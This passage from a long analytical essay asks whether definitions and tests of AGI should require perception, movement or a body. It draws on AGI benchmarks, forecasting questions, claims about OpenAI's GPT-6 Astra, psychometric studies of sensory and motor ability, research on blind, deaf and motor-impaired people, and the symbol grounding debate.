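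In 2022, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet about what AI would be able to do by 2029. One of its five tasks extended the coffee test from making one drink to working as a cook. The others were following a film, following a novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five, so a system that couldn't cook or see a film could still have counted as AGI by Marcus's standard.

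Marcus later drew up a list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a researcher who had left OpenAI, and the cook is not on it. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, gives some of the tasks: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus and Brundage said success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. None of the ten needs a body. The film and the video game most clearly need sight or hearing, so a text-only model could in principle fail both and still reach eight.

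The list therefore requires little sensory ability but exceptional writing ability. Roytburg uses it to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

Nilsson's employment test, from *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. If there were only ten jobs and four involved lifting or making things, a system without a body could score at most 6 out of 10. Adding a competent robot would raise the maximum to 10. This seems a sensible way to treat physical ability, because lacking a body lowers a system's score without erasing credit for everything else it can do. Nilsson also wanted one general system that could learn different jobs, as people do, rather than a separate machine for each.

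The Tong test makes the body central. Peng and colleagues think testers should examine AGI through physical and social interaction in a changing environment. They rate a system on five dimensions of ability (vision, language, cognition, motion and learning) and on its values, meaning what it tries to achieve when nobody has given it a task. Hearing has no dimension of its own, and the OECD's scales don't treat it separately either.

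Because the environment is simulated, the test needs no robot, and faulty motors can't be the reason for a clumsy movement. The test therefore answers the objection that Hendrycks and colleagues raise about measuring actuators, while still measuring coordination. Like other simulators, it is limited by how well its programmers have described the behavior of objects such as cloth or eggs.

### Embodiment as a route to AGI

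The Tong test belongs to a larger Chinese effort to develop AI that has a body. *China's Embodied AI*, a December 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this effort as nationwide. The report defines embodiment as the development of intelligence through interaction between body, brain and environment, and it includes virtual bodies as well as physical ones. National and local governments support the work, and coastal cities and provinces now have large centres for it, linked to leading universities and technology companies.

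According to CSET, Chinese researchers and officials want robots, drones and vehicles that will benefit the economy, and they also regard embodiment as a path to AGI. In the United States and Europe, many AI scientists and large companies instead think that language models, including multimodal ones, are the most promising path.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a very strong version of the American view. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the debate about how far text models could go, and that they would go all the way to AGI. OpenAI had by then abandoned video generation to concentrate on its main language models. Brockman's "text models" aren't strictly text-only, since OpenAI also wanted them to operate a computer by looking at its screen.

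Brockman and the Chinese researchers disagree mainly about how to reach AGI, which Morris and colleagues recognised is a separate question from what AGI is. Language models might even be the quickest way to build a machine that meets a definition requiring the ability to cook, if they turned out to be good at controlling robots.

The extent of funding and policy support for embodied AI in China is also weak evidence that AGI requires a body. A government with a large manufacturing industry has many reasons to want better robots, whatever it thinks about AGI. CSET recommends that the United States and its allies test China's claims against benchmarks and consider approaches beyond making language models larger. That advice is reasonable even for someone who doubts that embodiment will work.

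### When the definition is about work

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by the Australian publication Information Age, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this includes physical work, since people pay plumbers and nurses, though the definition doesn't mention it. But because the threshold is only "most" work, a system could leave all physical work to people and still qualify if that work were a small enough share of the total.

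Whether this definition of AGI requires a body depends on how much economically valuable work needs one. Suppose that 40% does. A system without a body could still qualify by outperforming people at more than five-sixths of the other 60%, because that would be more than half of the total. If 55% of the work needed a body, no system without one could qualify.

The answer also depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. A nurse spends part of a shift writing notes and part of it turning patients over in bed. An AI that can write the notes gets credit for that task, but it gets no credit for the job until it can do both. One could also weight the work by hours or by wages, and the answers might well differ.

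Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable" contains a value judgement, because what counts depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Physical work such as cooking is economically valuable in the ordinary sense when done in a restaurant, but earns nothing when done for one's children.

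Wages also respond to AI itself. If software made legal drafting almost free, people would spend less on it, and plumbers' share of total wages would probably rise. A system that had just passed a threshold measured in current wages could then fall below it without getting worse at anything. A definition of general intelligence shouldn't allow this, so an evaluator using the charter would have to fix the list of work as of some date.

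Hendrycks and colleagues avoid most of this by separating AGI from "Replacement AI", which must also do physical work. Whether there will still be jobs for plumbers is mainly a question about Replacement AI.

Information Age reports that OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This wording makes a body much less relevant, because few people would call a surgeon less smart after a hand injury. But as Johnson says, it doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with, or what it has to be smarter at.

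### How wording affects forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. They define AGI differently, and only the stricter definition requires a robot.

| | Weaker Metaculus question | Stricter Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | A text-based Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with expert-level questioning, in which people can also send images and audio |
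| **Knowledge and reasoning** | A test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and school mathematics read from images of the exam pages | At least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| **Other skills** | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen | Solving at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| **Body** | None | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

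A text-only model would fail the weaker question because it couldn't read the exam pages or see the game. The stricter one adds hearing and movement. Under its terms, the system should be able to build the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so forecasters have to predict whether the AI could use good robot hands, not whether the company that makes it will also make the hands. Hendrycks and colleagues could have included motor skill on the same terms. Both Metaculus questions also require a single system that can do everything on the list, which rules out connecting a chatbot to an unrelated factory arm.

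Adding a robotics requirement to a forecasting question can't make the forecast date earlier if everything else stays the same. A system has to meet every requirement, so the probability that it meets all of them by a given year is never higher than the probability that it meets the hardest one.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will pass the non-physical parts by a certain year, and a 50% chance that it will be able to build the car by then. The chance of both is at most 50%, so the robot requirement lowers the forecast for AGI from 80% to 50% or less. The chance of both is also at least 80% + 50% − 100% = 30%. If the two were independent, it would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. They probably aren't, because an AI that was good at research could help to solve robotics, which raises the chance of both towards 50%.

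The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", leaves robots out of its main milestones. It forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding and then AI research, and when it will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group omits robots because it expects AI to speed up AI research first. Researchers can do nearly all of that work at a computer, so an AI wouldn't need hands for it, and the resulting systems could work on robots later.

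Subtracting the AI Futures Project's date from the Metaculus one doesn't measure the effect of requiring a robot, because the forecasts also differ in other ways. The project's cognitive standard is much higher. The Metaculus question requires exam and programming scores that were chosen when those tests were hard for AI, while the project requires AI that matches the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Removing the robot requirement should bring the date forward, but raising the cognitive standard should push it back, and either effect could be larger. The Metaculus question also resolves only after a public announcement of a system that meets its criteria, and a company might have such a system for months before announcing it. The Metaculus forecast combines the views of anyone who takes part, whereas the project's comes from a small team with a shared model of AI progress.

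Even the two Metaculus questions don't isolate the effect of requiring a robot, because their conversation and knowledge requirements also differ. To measure how much later people expect AGI when a robot is required, one would have to ask the same forecasters two questions that differed only in the model car task.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further that weekend, writing that AGI had arrived.

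Brockman was vaguer in an interview recorded before the announcement. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. He said the company had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way.

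Brockman was most impressed by Astra's use of a computer. OpenAI had hoped since 2015 to train an AI that worked from the pixels on a screen and used a keyboard and mouse, because it could then operate any program that a person could. Using a computer this way requires a kind of sight and a kind of movement, but not a body. Hendrycks and colleagues drew a similar boundary when they gave points for moving a pointer but none for moving an arm.

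Huang had defined AGI in March, when he also declared that it had been achieved. According to Roytburg, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it meant the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. He didn't mention this definition in September. A software company's founder can do nearly everything by typing and talking, so Huang's test requires no body and perhaps no eyes, though it does require customers. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a company would remain hypothetical until somebody, or some AI agent, had done it.

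A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on AGI, compared the claims with tests that researchers had already proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web (2026), however, reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans. That phrase is a loose definition, but it can't be used to check whether he was right.

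AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Its direct evidence on Astra covers reasoning, using computers, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other dimensions researchers have proposed.

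The paper reviews the coffee test, the robot student test and the employment test, but it reports no results for Astra from the coffee or robot student tests. The lack of results doesn't mean that Astra failed them. Astra is software, so before anyone could give it the coffee test, they would have to decide which robot it would use, how much practice to allow and whether to attribute a dropped jug to Astra or to the robot.

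The physical tests account for only some of the gaps, however. These are Astra's scores on several tests that need no robot:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working by typed commands) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

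The figures, including the score of 57.9%, show that Astra still had a lot to improve on at desk work, though not that people do better, because these tests are hard and the figures come without a human comparison. Astra got a near-perfect result in one setup on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to act in unfamiliar game-like environments. That doesn't settle whether it was AGI, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

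AGI Society also points out that people sometimes credit one model with another's achievements. For example, a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra formalised and verified it. Nor should people credit a model with another system's physical abilities. If Astra can't cook, a robot that can doesn't make Astra more general unless Astra is controlling it.

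Most critics who spoke to journalists about the claims didn't mention the lack of a body. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may have been thinking of physical tasks such as tying shoelaces, but he was talking about whether Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. Johnson objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to support the claim.

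Musser spoke to two pioneers of AGI research for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less material than current models need. Goertzel, whose robot student would have to find its way to lectures, had been using Astra and found that it helped him work faster but lacked a creative spark. Needing so much material and lacking creativity would both be faults even in a system with skilled hands.

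Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds almost the opposite view. He told Musser that AGI arrived when AI began to have language, and he and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that it was here. He argues that predicting the next word of a text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that learns to do it gains much broader abilities, including some that nobody trained it for. His definition doesn't require a body, eyes or ears. It also sets no minimum level of skill, since he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate.

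The claims about Astra would have been controversial even if no one had proposed testing AGI with robots. The economist Basil Halperin, who told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, gave an example that involved no physical work. He had asked GPT-5.6, another OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

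## Are perceptual and motor abilities part of general intelligence in people?

Nearly every definition of AGI is modeled on people, so it matters whether their general intelligence includes seeing, hearing and moving. One way to find out is to check whether people with sharper senses or steadier hands also tend to reason better. Another is to test whether growing up without sight, hearing or normal movement impairs reasoning.

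### Visual puzzles

Carroll listed the eight broad abilities in his model roughly in order of how closely each relates to g. In the list as Kyllonen gives it, fluid reasoning comes first, visual perception fourth, auditory perception fifth, and two kinds of speed last. The list doesn't include psychomotor ability. Excluding abilities from a definition of AGI because they relate only weakly to g would therefore mean excluding speed before sight or hearing, yet Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten domains.

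IQ tests give a better idea of how strong the relationship is. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale has four parts: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Perceptual reasoning is mostly visual and includes copying a pattern with coloured blocks. *A Strong Interactive Link between Sensory Discriminations and Intelligence* (Melnick, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) reports that each part correlates with total IQ at .72 to .86, but these figures are inflated because the total includes the part. The correlations between the parts are a fairer measure. They range from .45 to .64, so any two parts share about 20% to 41% of their variation.

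Visual tests group statistically with other intelligence tests, but copying a block pattern takes reasoning as well as perception. Kyllonen regards g as identical or nearly identical to fluid reasoning. If he is right, a visual test could load heavily on g just because it takes a lot of reasoning. To find out whether perception itself is related to intelligence, psychologists need tasks that require as little reasoning as possible, such as saying which of two notes is higher.

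### Telling notes, colours and weights apart

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, examined how well people could distinguish sounds, lights and weights. Some of them were pupils at a village school. Those with finer discrimination tended to be the brighter ones, but the correlations were only small to medium. Spearman thought that crude measurement was hiding a much closer relationship, and he corrected for it with a formula that psychologists still use:

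corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is how well a test's results agree when the same people take it twice. If the observed correlation is .30 and the two reliabilities are .50 and .60, the corrected correlation is .30 ÷ √(.50 × .60), or about .55. After correcting his correlations this way, Spearman concluded that general discrimination and general intelligence correspond almost perfectly. He withdrew the claim a few years later, then made it again.

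The correction is legitimate, but its results are less trustworthy when the tests are unreliable. If each test has a reliability of .30, the correction raises the same observed correlation of .30 to a perfect 1.

Larger modern samples confirm that single sensory tests are only weakly related to intelligence. Acton and Schroeder (2001), in *Sensory discrimination as related to general intelligence*, gave 899 people 13 cognitive tests and tests of pitch and colour discrimination. Pitch discrimination correlated with general intelligence (g) at .21 and colour discrimination at .31, so g accounted for about 4% of the variation in pitch scores and 10% in colour scores. They concluded that sensory discrimination is relatively distinct from general intelligence.

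But Spearman's claim was about what the different kinds of discrimination have in common, so weak results for pitch or colour alone don't refute it. Deary, Bell and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory discrimination and intelligence*, tested his claim on schoolchildren and found a correlation of .92 between general discrimination and general intelligence. They also reanalysed Acton and Schroeder's data and found a correlation of .68.

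It may seem odd that correlations of .21 and .31 can turn into .68. In a simplified model with one factor behind both sensory tests, the correlation between that factor and g is:

√(pitch-with-g × colour-with-g ÷ pitch-with-colour)

If pitch and colour discrimination correlated at .14, the formula would give √(.21 × .31 ÷ .14) = .68. The shared factor would then account for only about 10% of the differences between people in pitch discrimination and about 21% in colour discrimination. So general discrimination may well be close to general intelligence, even though most of the differences in how well people tell notes apart come from something else.

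*Correspondence Between the General Ability to Discriminate Sensory Stimuli and General Intelligence* reports a similar figure, .78, from 1,330 children aged 5 to 10. Ten-year-olds do better than five-year-olds at almost everything, so unless the analysis adjusts for age, a sample like this can make two abilities look more closely related than they are.

These tasks also may not be purely sensory. In *Visual orientation discrimination skills*, a 2023 study, people compared the tilt of two striped patches that appeared within two seconds. They had to remember the first patch while looking at the second, and the paper acknowledges that short-term memory might explain the correlation with intelligence. Comparing two notes also requires remembering the first, so the same explanation might apply.

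### A strong result that shrank

Melnick and colleagues reported a much stronger relationship, and from a single visual task. People watched a patch of stripes drift left or right for a fraction of a second and said which way it had gone. The researchers worked out the shortest exposure at which each person could usually get the direction right. Strangely, people need longer when the patch is large. The measure of interest, called spatial suppression, was the size of this handicap:

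suppression = log₁₀(shortest exposure for a large patch) − log₁₀(shortest exposure for a small patch)

Someone who needs 40 milliseconds for the small patch and 80 for the large one scores log₁₀(2), or about 0.30. People with higher IQs had higher scores. Melnick and colleagues suggested that an intelligent brain is good at suppressing irrelevant information, such as large movements in the background.

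Other researchers then repeated the experiment. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza (2018), in *Testing the link between visual suppression and intelligence*, found a weaker relationship and described a larger study by Troche and colleagues that found none. Makowski, Rammsayer and colleagues (2022), in *On the interplay of temporal resolution power and spatial suppression*, ran the largest of these tests. Their team included Duje Tadin, who had worked on the original study, and they used the same software and equipment.

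| Study | People | Correlation between suppression and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Melnick and colleagues, first experiment | 12 | .64 |
| Melnick and colleagues, second experiment | 53 | .71 |
| Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza | 47 | .43 |
| Troche and colleagues | 177 | −.01 |
| Makowski and colleagues | 273 | −.17 |

The first experiment is weak evidence because it had only 12 people, and its correlation of .64 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .9. The second is harder to attribute to chance. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza found that when they removed the 17 people with IQs above 120, the correlation among the other 36 fell to .41, so the highest scorers probably produced much of the effect. Age might also help explain the difference between Melnick's and Makowski's results, since Melnick's second group averaged 33 years old and Makowski's 22, and suppression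 weakens with age. But the volunteers in the 2018 replication were young too, and they did show a positive correlation. Given the sample sizes, there is most likely no important positive relationship in young adults.

Even if the original result had held up, it would have been an odd argument for including sight in general intelligence, because a high suppression score partly reflects seeing large movements less well.

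Makowski and colleagues found that timing ability predicted intelligence. Their volunteers judged, for example, which of two very short noises lasted longer or whether a rhythm was regular. A factor based on four such tasks accounted for 33% of the variation in g, and once the analysis included timing, suppression explained no significant additional variation. The tasks used sound, but Makowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which the relationship between timing and intelligence didn't depend on the sense used. This suggests that the link between the senses and intelligence isn't particularly sensory.

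### Joysticks and pedals

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought that motor skill had little to do with intelligence, and that no general motor skill existed. The US Air Force had a practical reason to check, because it was using tests of both intelligence and motor skill to choose pilots.

*Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests* (Ree and Carretta, 1995; first published in 1994) compared 354 recruits' scores on four written tests of words and mathematics with their scores on three joystick tests. In one joystick test, recruits used two joysticks to keep a circle on an airplane moving around the screen. In another, they kept cross-hairs on a target, first alone and then while pressing matching keys to cancel digits that appeared at random.

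The raw correlations between the written and motor scores averaged only about .13. But the Air Force had already turned away people with low written scores, and having few low scorers in a sample reduces correlations. Ree and Carretta estimated that the average would have been .26 among unselected people. After this correction, the average loading on g was .82 for the written tests and .34 for the motor scores. This means g explains about 67% of the variation in written scores but only about 12% of the variation in motor scores (the squares of the loadings).

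The more a motor score depended on steering, the less it had to do with g. The score with the highest loading on g, at .51, was the speed of cancelling digits, in which the recruit had to read a number and find its key while busy with something else. The score for keeping the cross-hairs on target during the same task loaded only .22 on g, but .73 on a separate factor that all the motor scores shared. Adding the motor tests to the analysis hardly changed g, as none of the written tests' loadings moved by more than .04.

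Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999), in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*, found a much closer relationship. They gave 161 young adults a wide range of cognitive tests and at least 16 motor tests, which used a joystick and foot pedals, and had them take all the motor tests twice. A general motor factor correlated at .67 with general cognitive ability, which they interpreted as working memory, and at .32 with the ability to estimate time. Because the two cognitive factors were independent of each other, together they accounted for 55% of the variation in general motor ability (.67² + .32² = .55).

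That is consistent with the .34 from the recruits, because a single test score includes luck and whatever is peculiar to the test, while a factor based on many tests mostly leaves these out, as in the studies of pitch and colour. Time estimation may matter for judging when to move, and it also predicted g in the study by Makowski and colleagues, which used no motor tests.

Chaiken and colleagues also found a second motor factor, which appeared only when people repeated the tests. It correlated at .49 with processing speed but was unrelated to working memory, and most of its variation was not shared with any cognitive ability they measured. Improvement from practising a movement therefore seems largely separate from those abilities.

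### What the correlations leave undecided

Ree and Carretta suggested that motor tests load on g because people have to reason while taking them. Similarly, in the first ten minutes of a new video game, the winner is often the person who works out the rules fastest, but after a month it is more likely to be the one with quick hands. If this explanation is right, motor tests measure reasoning because taking them requires it, just as a handwritten exam measures handwriting.

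The findings of Chaiken and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. They concluded that working memory limits people's first attempts, as one would expect if understanding the task were the hard part. But their general motor factor covered the repeated tests as well as the first ones, and they say that processing speed limits practised skill *in addition* to the other abilities. So working memory probably does more than help people follow the instructions. People may need it the whole time they are coordinating two hands and two feet.

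A correlation can also come from a common cause. Tall people tend to have long arms because the same genes and diet affect both, but arm length isn't part of height. *Genetic Pleiotropy Explains Associations between Musical Auditory Discrimination and Intelligence* attributes the link between musical discrimination and IQ to pleiotropy, which means that the same genes influence both. It adds that intelligence also correlates with the ability to tell apart brightness, colours, the roughness and weight of objects, and the positions of one's own limbs. It would be surprising if all of these abilities were separate parts of intelligence. Some general feature of a healthy nervous system is a simpler explanation.

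The low g loadings of perceptual and motor abilities don't justify excluding them from intelligence either. Even in CHC theory, broad abilities are partly independent of g, and if g matters as little as Stankov thinks, a weak relationship with it is little reason to exclude an ability. Kyllonen quotes Wendy Johnson, a psychologist who helped develop a rival to the CHC model, as complaining that factor analysis only returns what researchers put into it and that no task measures just one ability.

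The correlations can show that people with fine senses or steady hands are a little more intelligent on average, but not what would happen to someone's intelligence without those abilities. Finding that out requires studying people who have never had them.

### How psychologists test people who are blind or deaf

Examiners adapt IQ tests for people who can't see the test materials or hear the questions. They usually give blind people only the verbal parts of a test such as the Wechsler scales, in which the examiner asks them aloud to define words, explain how two things are alike, or repeat digits backwards. For deaf people, they usually rely on the nonverbal parts, such as block patterns and picture puzzles, and explain the tasks in sign language or by gesture.

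When testing blind people, examiners treat verbal ability as the real measure and leave out visual processing, while for deaf people they treat visual reasoning as the real measure and leave out or discount spoken and written language. Both practices assume that half the test can stand in for the whole, which is reasonable if the halves correlate well and both reflect the same general ability. But the correlations come mostly from people who can see and hear, so they need to be checked in blind and deaf people.

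Blind children with no other disability tend to score around the average on the verbal scales of intelligence tests, and often do better than sighted children at remembering digits. In *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ* (1994), the psychologist Jeffery Braden pooled the research on deaf people and found that their nonverbal scores were on average only a few points below those of hearing people, though their verbal scores were about 15 points lower.

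Deafness is probably not the direct cause of the verbal gap between deaf and hearing children, so the gap is weak evidence that intelligence requires hearing. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children get little usable language in their first years. Deaf children of deaf parents, who grow up with sign language, score at or above the hearing average on nonverbal tests. Children seem to need language in a form they can take in, not necessarily speech.

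Saying that blind people have normal intelligence is somewhat circular if the examiner has removed every item that requires sight. Someone who insisted that visual processing was part of intelligence could reply that the score leaves out a part on which a blind person would get zero. Under the Hendrycks definition, a blind professor would get zero on that part. The adapted tests can't refute this objection, because it is about what to count as intelligence. They do show that vocabulary, memory and verbal reasoning develop normally in people who have never seen anything, and that result isn't circular, because it could have turned out otherwise.

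Some tests avoid the problem by replacing the visual items with ones people can feel, such as textured blocks instead of coloured ones. Experiments with touch have shown that the CHC category of visual processing includes abilities that don't depend on sight. Marmor and Zaback reported in 1976 that people blind from birth could judge by touch whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. They took longer the further one shape was turned from the other, as sighted people do with pictures, so they were apparently rotating the shapes in their minds. A definition of artificial general intelligence could therefore include mental rotation without requiring sight.

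Much less is known about people who are deaf and blind from birth. They are rare, many have conditions that also affect the brain, and the standard IQ tests have no norms for them, so no average score is reliable. Some deafblind people have earned university degrees and written books, so deafblindness does not rule out high intellectual achievement. But the best known of them, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and successful people get more attention than others.

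### Growing up with little movement

Many developmental psychologists think that infants learn about objects, space and cause and effect by crawling, grasping and dropping things. If these actions were essential, children who could never do them should fall behind.

Spinal muscular atrophy is close to a natural test of whether motor abilities are part of general intelligence. It is a genetic disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles waste away. Children with type I show symptoms in their first six months, and most die in infancy without treatment. Those with type II learn to sit but never to walk, while those with type III learn to walk.

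*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review, summarises the main study, by von Gontard and colleagues (2002). They compared 96 children and adolescents with the disease (18 with type I, 58 with type II and 20 with type III) with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The younger ones took Raven's matrices and the Kaufman battery, a general test of children's abilities, and those aged 12 and over took a Wechsler scale. The children with the disease had normal intelligence, with no difference between the three types. The adolescents with the disease scored higher than the comparison group, perhaps because they had found ways to compensate for what their bodies couldn't do.

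The children in the study weren't typical of everyone with the disease, though. The study began with 261 patients, of whom 128 had died, most of them with type I. Some of the patients counted as type I were borderline type II. The result therefore applies mostly to children who could sit and use their hands to some extent, and much less to children who could hardly move at all.

A 2026 review, *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, also reports that overall IQ is usually normal in types II and III. Verbal comprehension is generally at or near the average, but working memory and processing speed are lower, especially in type II. Children with more severe motor impairment have lower processing speed.

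The low speed scores have an obvious explanation. The Wechsler scales measure processing speed by having people make pencil marks against the clock, which is hard with weak hands however fast one thinks, so this difficulty is clearly construct-irrelevant. The low working memory scores are harder to explain this way, because the main tests involve repeating digits aloud. Perhaps moving about helps working memory to develop. But the faulty gene could also affect the brain directly, and then the poor scores would not be evidence about the effect of movement. In adults, however, *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* found that the people with less physical ability did better on tests of executive function, the group of skills used to control attention and plan, which includes working memory.

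The findings for type I are much less encouraging. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children whose thinking was impaired, though it also mentions frequent reports of children with the disease who seem brighter than their peers. Infants this ill usually take developmental tests that include motor items, and the 2026 review found that their scores for large movements were the lowest and lowered the total most. A child who can't roll over loses marks for it, so anyone who looked only at the total could mistake muscle weakness for impaired thinking.

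### People born without hands

The intelligence tests provide little evidence about the more specific idea that people understand others' movements by rehearsing them in their own motor system. For example, someone who watches a friend pick up a cup would weakly simulate picking it up. If this is true, people born without arms should have trouble understanding other people's arm movements.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in 2016 with five people born without upper limbs and 27 people with typical bodies. The five could recognise, anticipate and remember arm and hand actions as well as the others, although they had never performed them, so having arms isn't necessary for understanding what arms do. A 2023 follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, added three more people and was more favourable to the rehearsal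 theory. It concluded that simulating a movement can help when conditions make an action hard to recognise, so having arms is apparently of some use.

Researchers have disagreed more about a task in which people see a picture of a hand turned to some angle and say whether it is a left or a right hand. According to the review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, people answer more slowly when it would be difficult to put their own hand in that position, and many researchers took this as evidence that people imagine moving their hand there. Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, objected that people with motor impairments show the same slowing, so the effect could come from knowing how hands bend.

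Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, compared people born with one hand, people who had lost a hand later and people with two hands. Those born with one hand made more errors in these judgements than the other two groups. The amputees were also missing a hand but had once used it, so the difference seems to depend on having used both hands at some time in one's life. This supports the causal claim that movement can help people to acquire an ability, but it doesn't show that movement is part of the ability. The people born with one hand had also never seen a second hand of their own, so sight may explain some of the difference.

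The difference is small and specific in any case. Nobody has suggested that people born without a hand are less intelligent.

### A missing sense and no senses at all

In all these cases, people have other ways of finding out about the world. Blind people hear, touch things and walk around, and they learn much about colour from conversation. Deaf people see. Children with spinal muscular atrophy see and hear, and can usually ask somebody to bring them whatever they want to look at. Many people born without arms use their feet very skilfully.

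The evidence from people is therefore strong against the claim that general reasoning requires any one of sight, hearing or normal movement in particular, but much weaker against the claim that it requires at least one of them. A definition of AGI that followed people closely might require some rich way of perceiving the world without specifying which. Burnell and colleagues seem to take this approach when they say that a system may not need every modality. Such a definition would include the blind professor but not necessarily a text-only model.

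No human case could show whether a system with no senses at all can have general intelligence. A child who had never been able to see, hear, feel or move couldn't learn a language, so an examiner couldn't use questions to find out whether the child could think.

Even that child would have a human brain, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years in animals that had to find food and avoid being eaten. Some of what those animals gained from seeing and moving may be built into its structure from birth. People born blind use parts of the brain that normally process sight for other work, including touch and language. A text-only model has no such inheritance, although it learns from far more writing than any person could read.

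## Can something think without senses or a body?

Nobody who has lived without any senses has been able to describe it, so philosophers have mostly argued from imagined cases. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and Aquinas that nothing is in the intellect that wasn't first in the senses. Plato and Descartes thought a mind could manage without them. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, collects these views and notes that even Aristotle and Aquinas made an exception for angels. Their claim was about people, so anyone trying to show that AGI requires senses would have to defend it for every possible thinker. They would also have to say whether the senses are part of thinking, needed to learn to think, or needed to use what has been learned.

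### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad, who proposed the robot version of Turing's test, also gave the best-known argument that words need a connection to the senses. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each word you look up is defined in more characters, which you then have to look up too. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean, as scholars have with ancient scripts, because they know what the world is like and what people tend to write about. Someone learning Chinese as a first language, with no other source of information, seems to have no chance. Harnad thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in that position.

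He argues that such a program moves symbols around according to their shapes, whatever they mean. Defining one symbol in terms of others doesn't solve the problem, because those symbols need meanings too. He concludes that at least some symbols must get their meaning from something that isn't a symbol, and he suggests that this is the ability to pick out, through the senses, the things the symbols stand for. A child who can tell horses from mules and stripes from spots has grounded "horse" and "stripes". If she is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she could recognise a zebra the first time she saw one.

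*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) estimates how many words a learner would have to ground this way by treating a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. If "big" means "not small" and "small" means "not big", the learner has to get one of them from somewhere else. The paper reports that the smallest set of words that breaks every such circle is about 1% of the dictionary. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, puts it at around 1,000 words, and many different sets would work. So even if he is right, a mind might in principle need rather little sensory experience, and no particular sense, since a blind child can ground "horse" by touch.

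Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the argument was aimed at symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, and in 1990 Harnad thought networks were a natural candidate for connecting names to things. But his network would have learned from images of horses, so the argument still applies to a text-only model, which learns from the word "horse".

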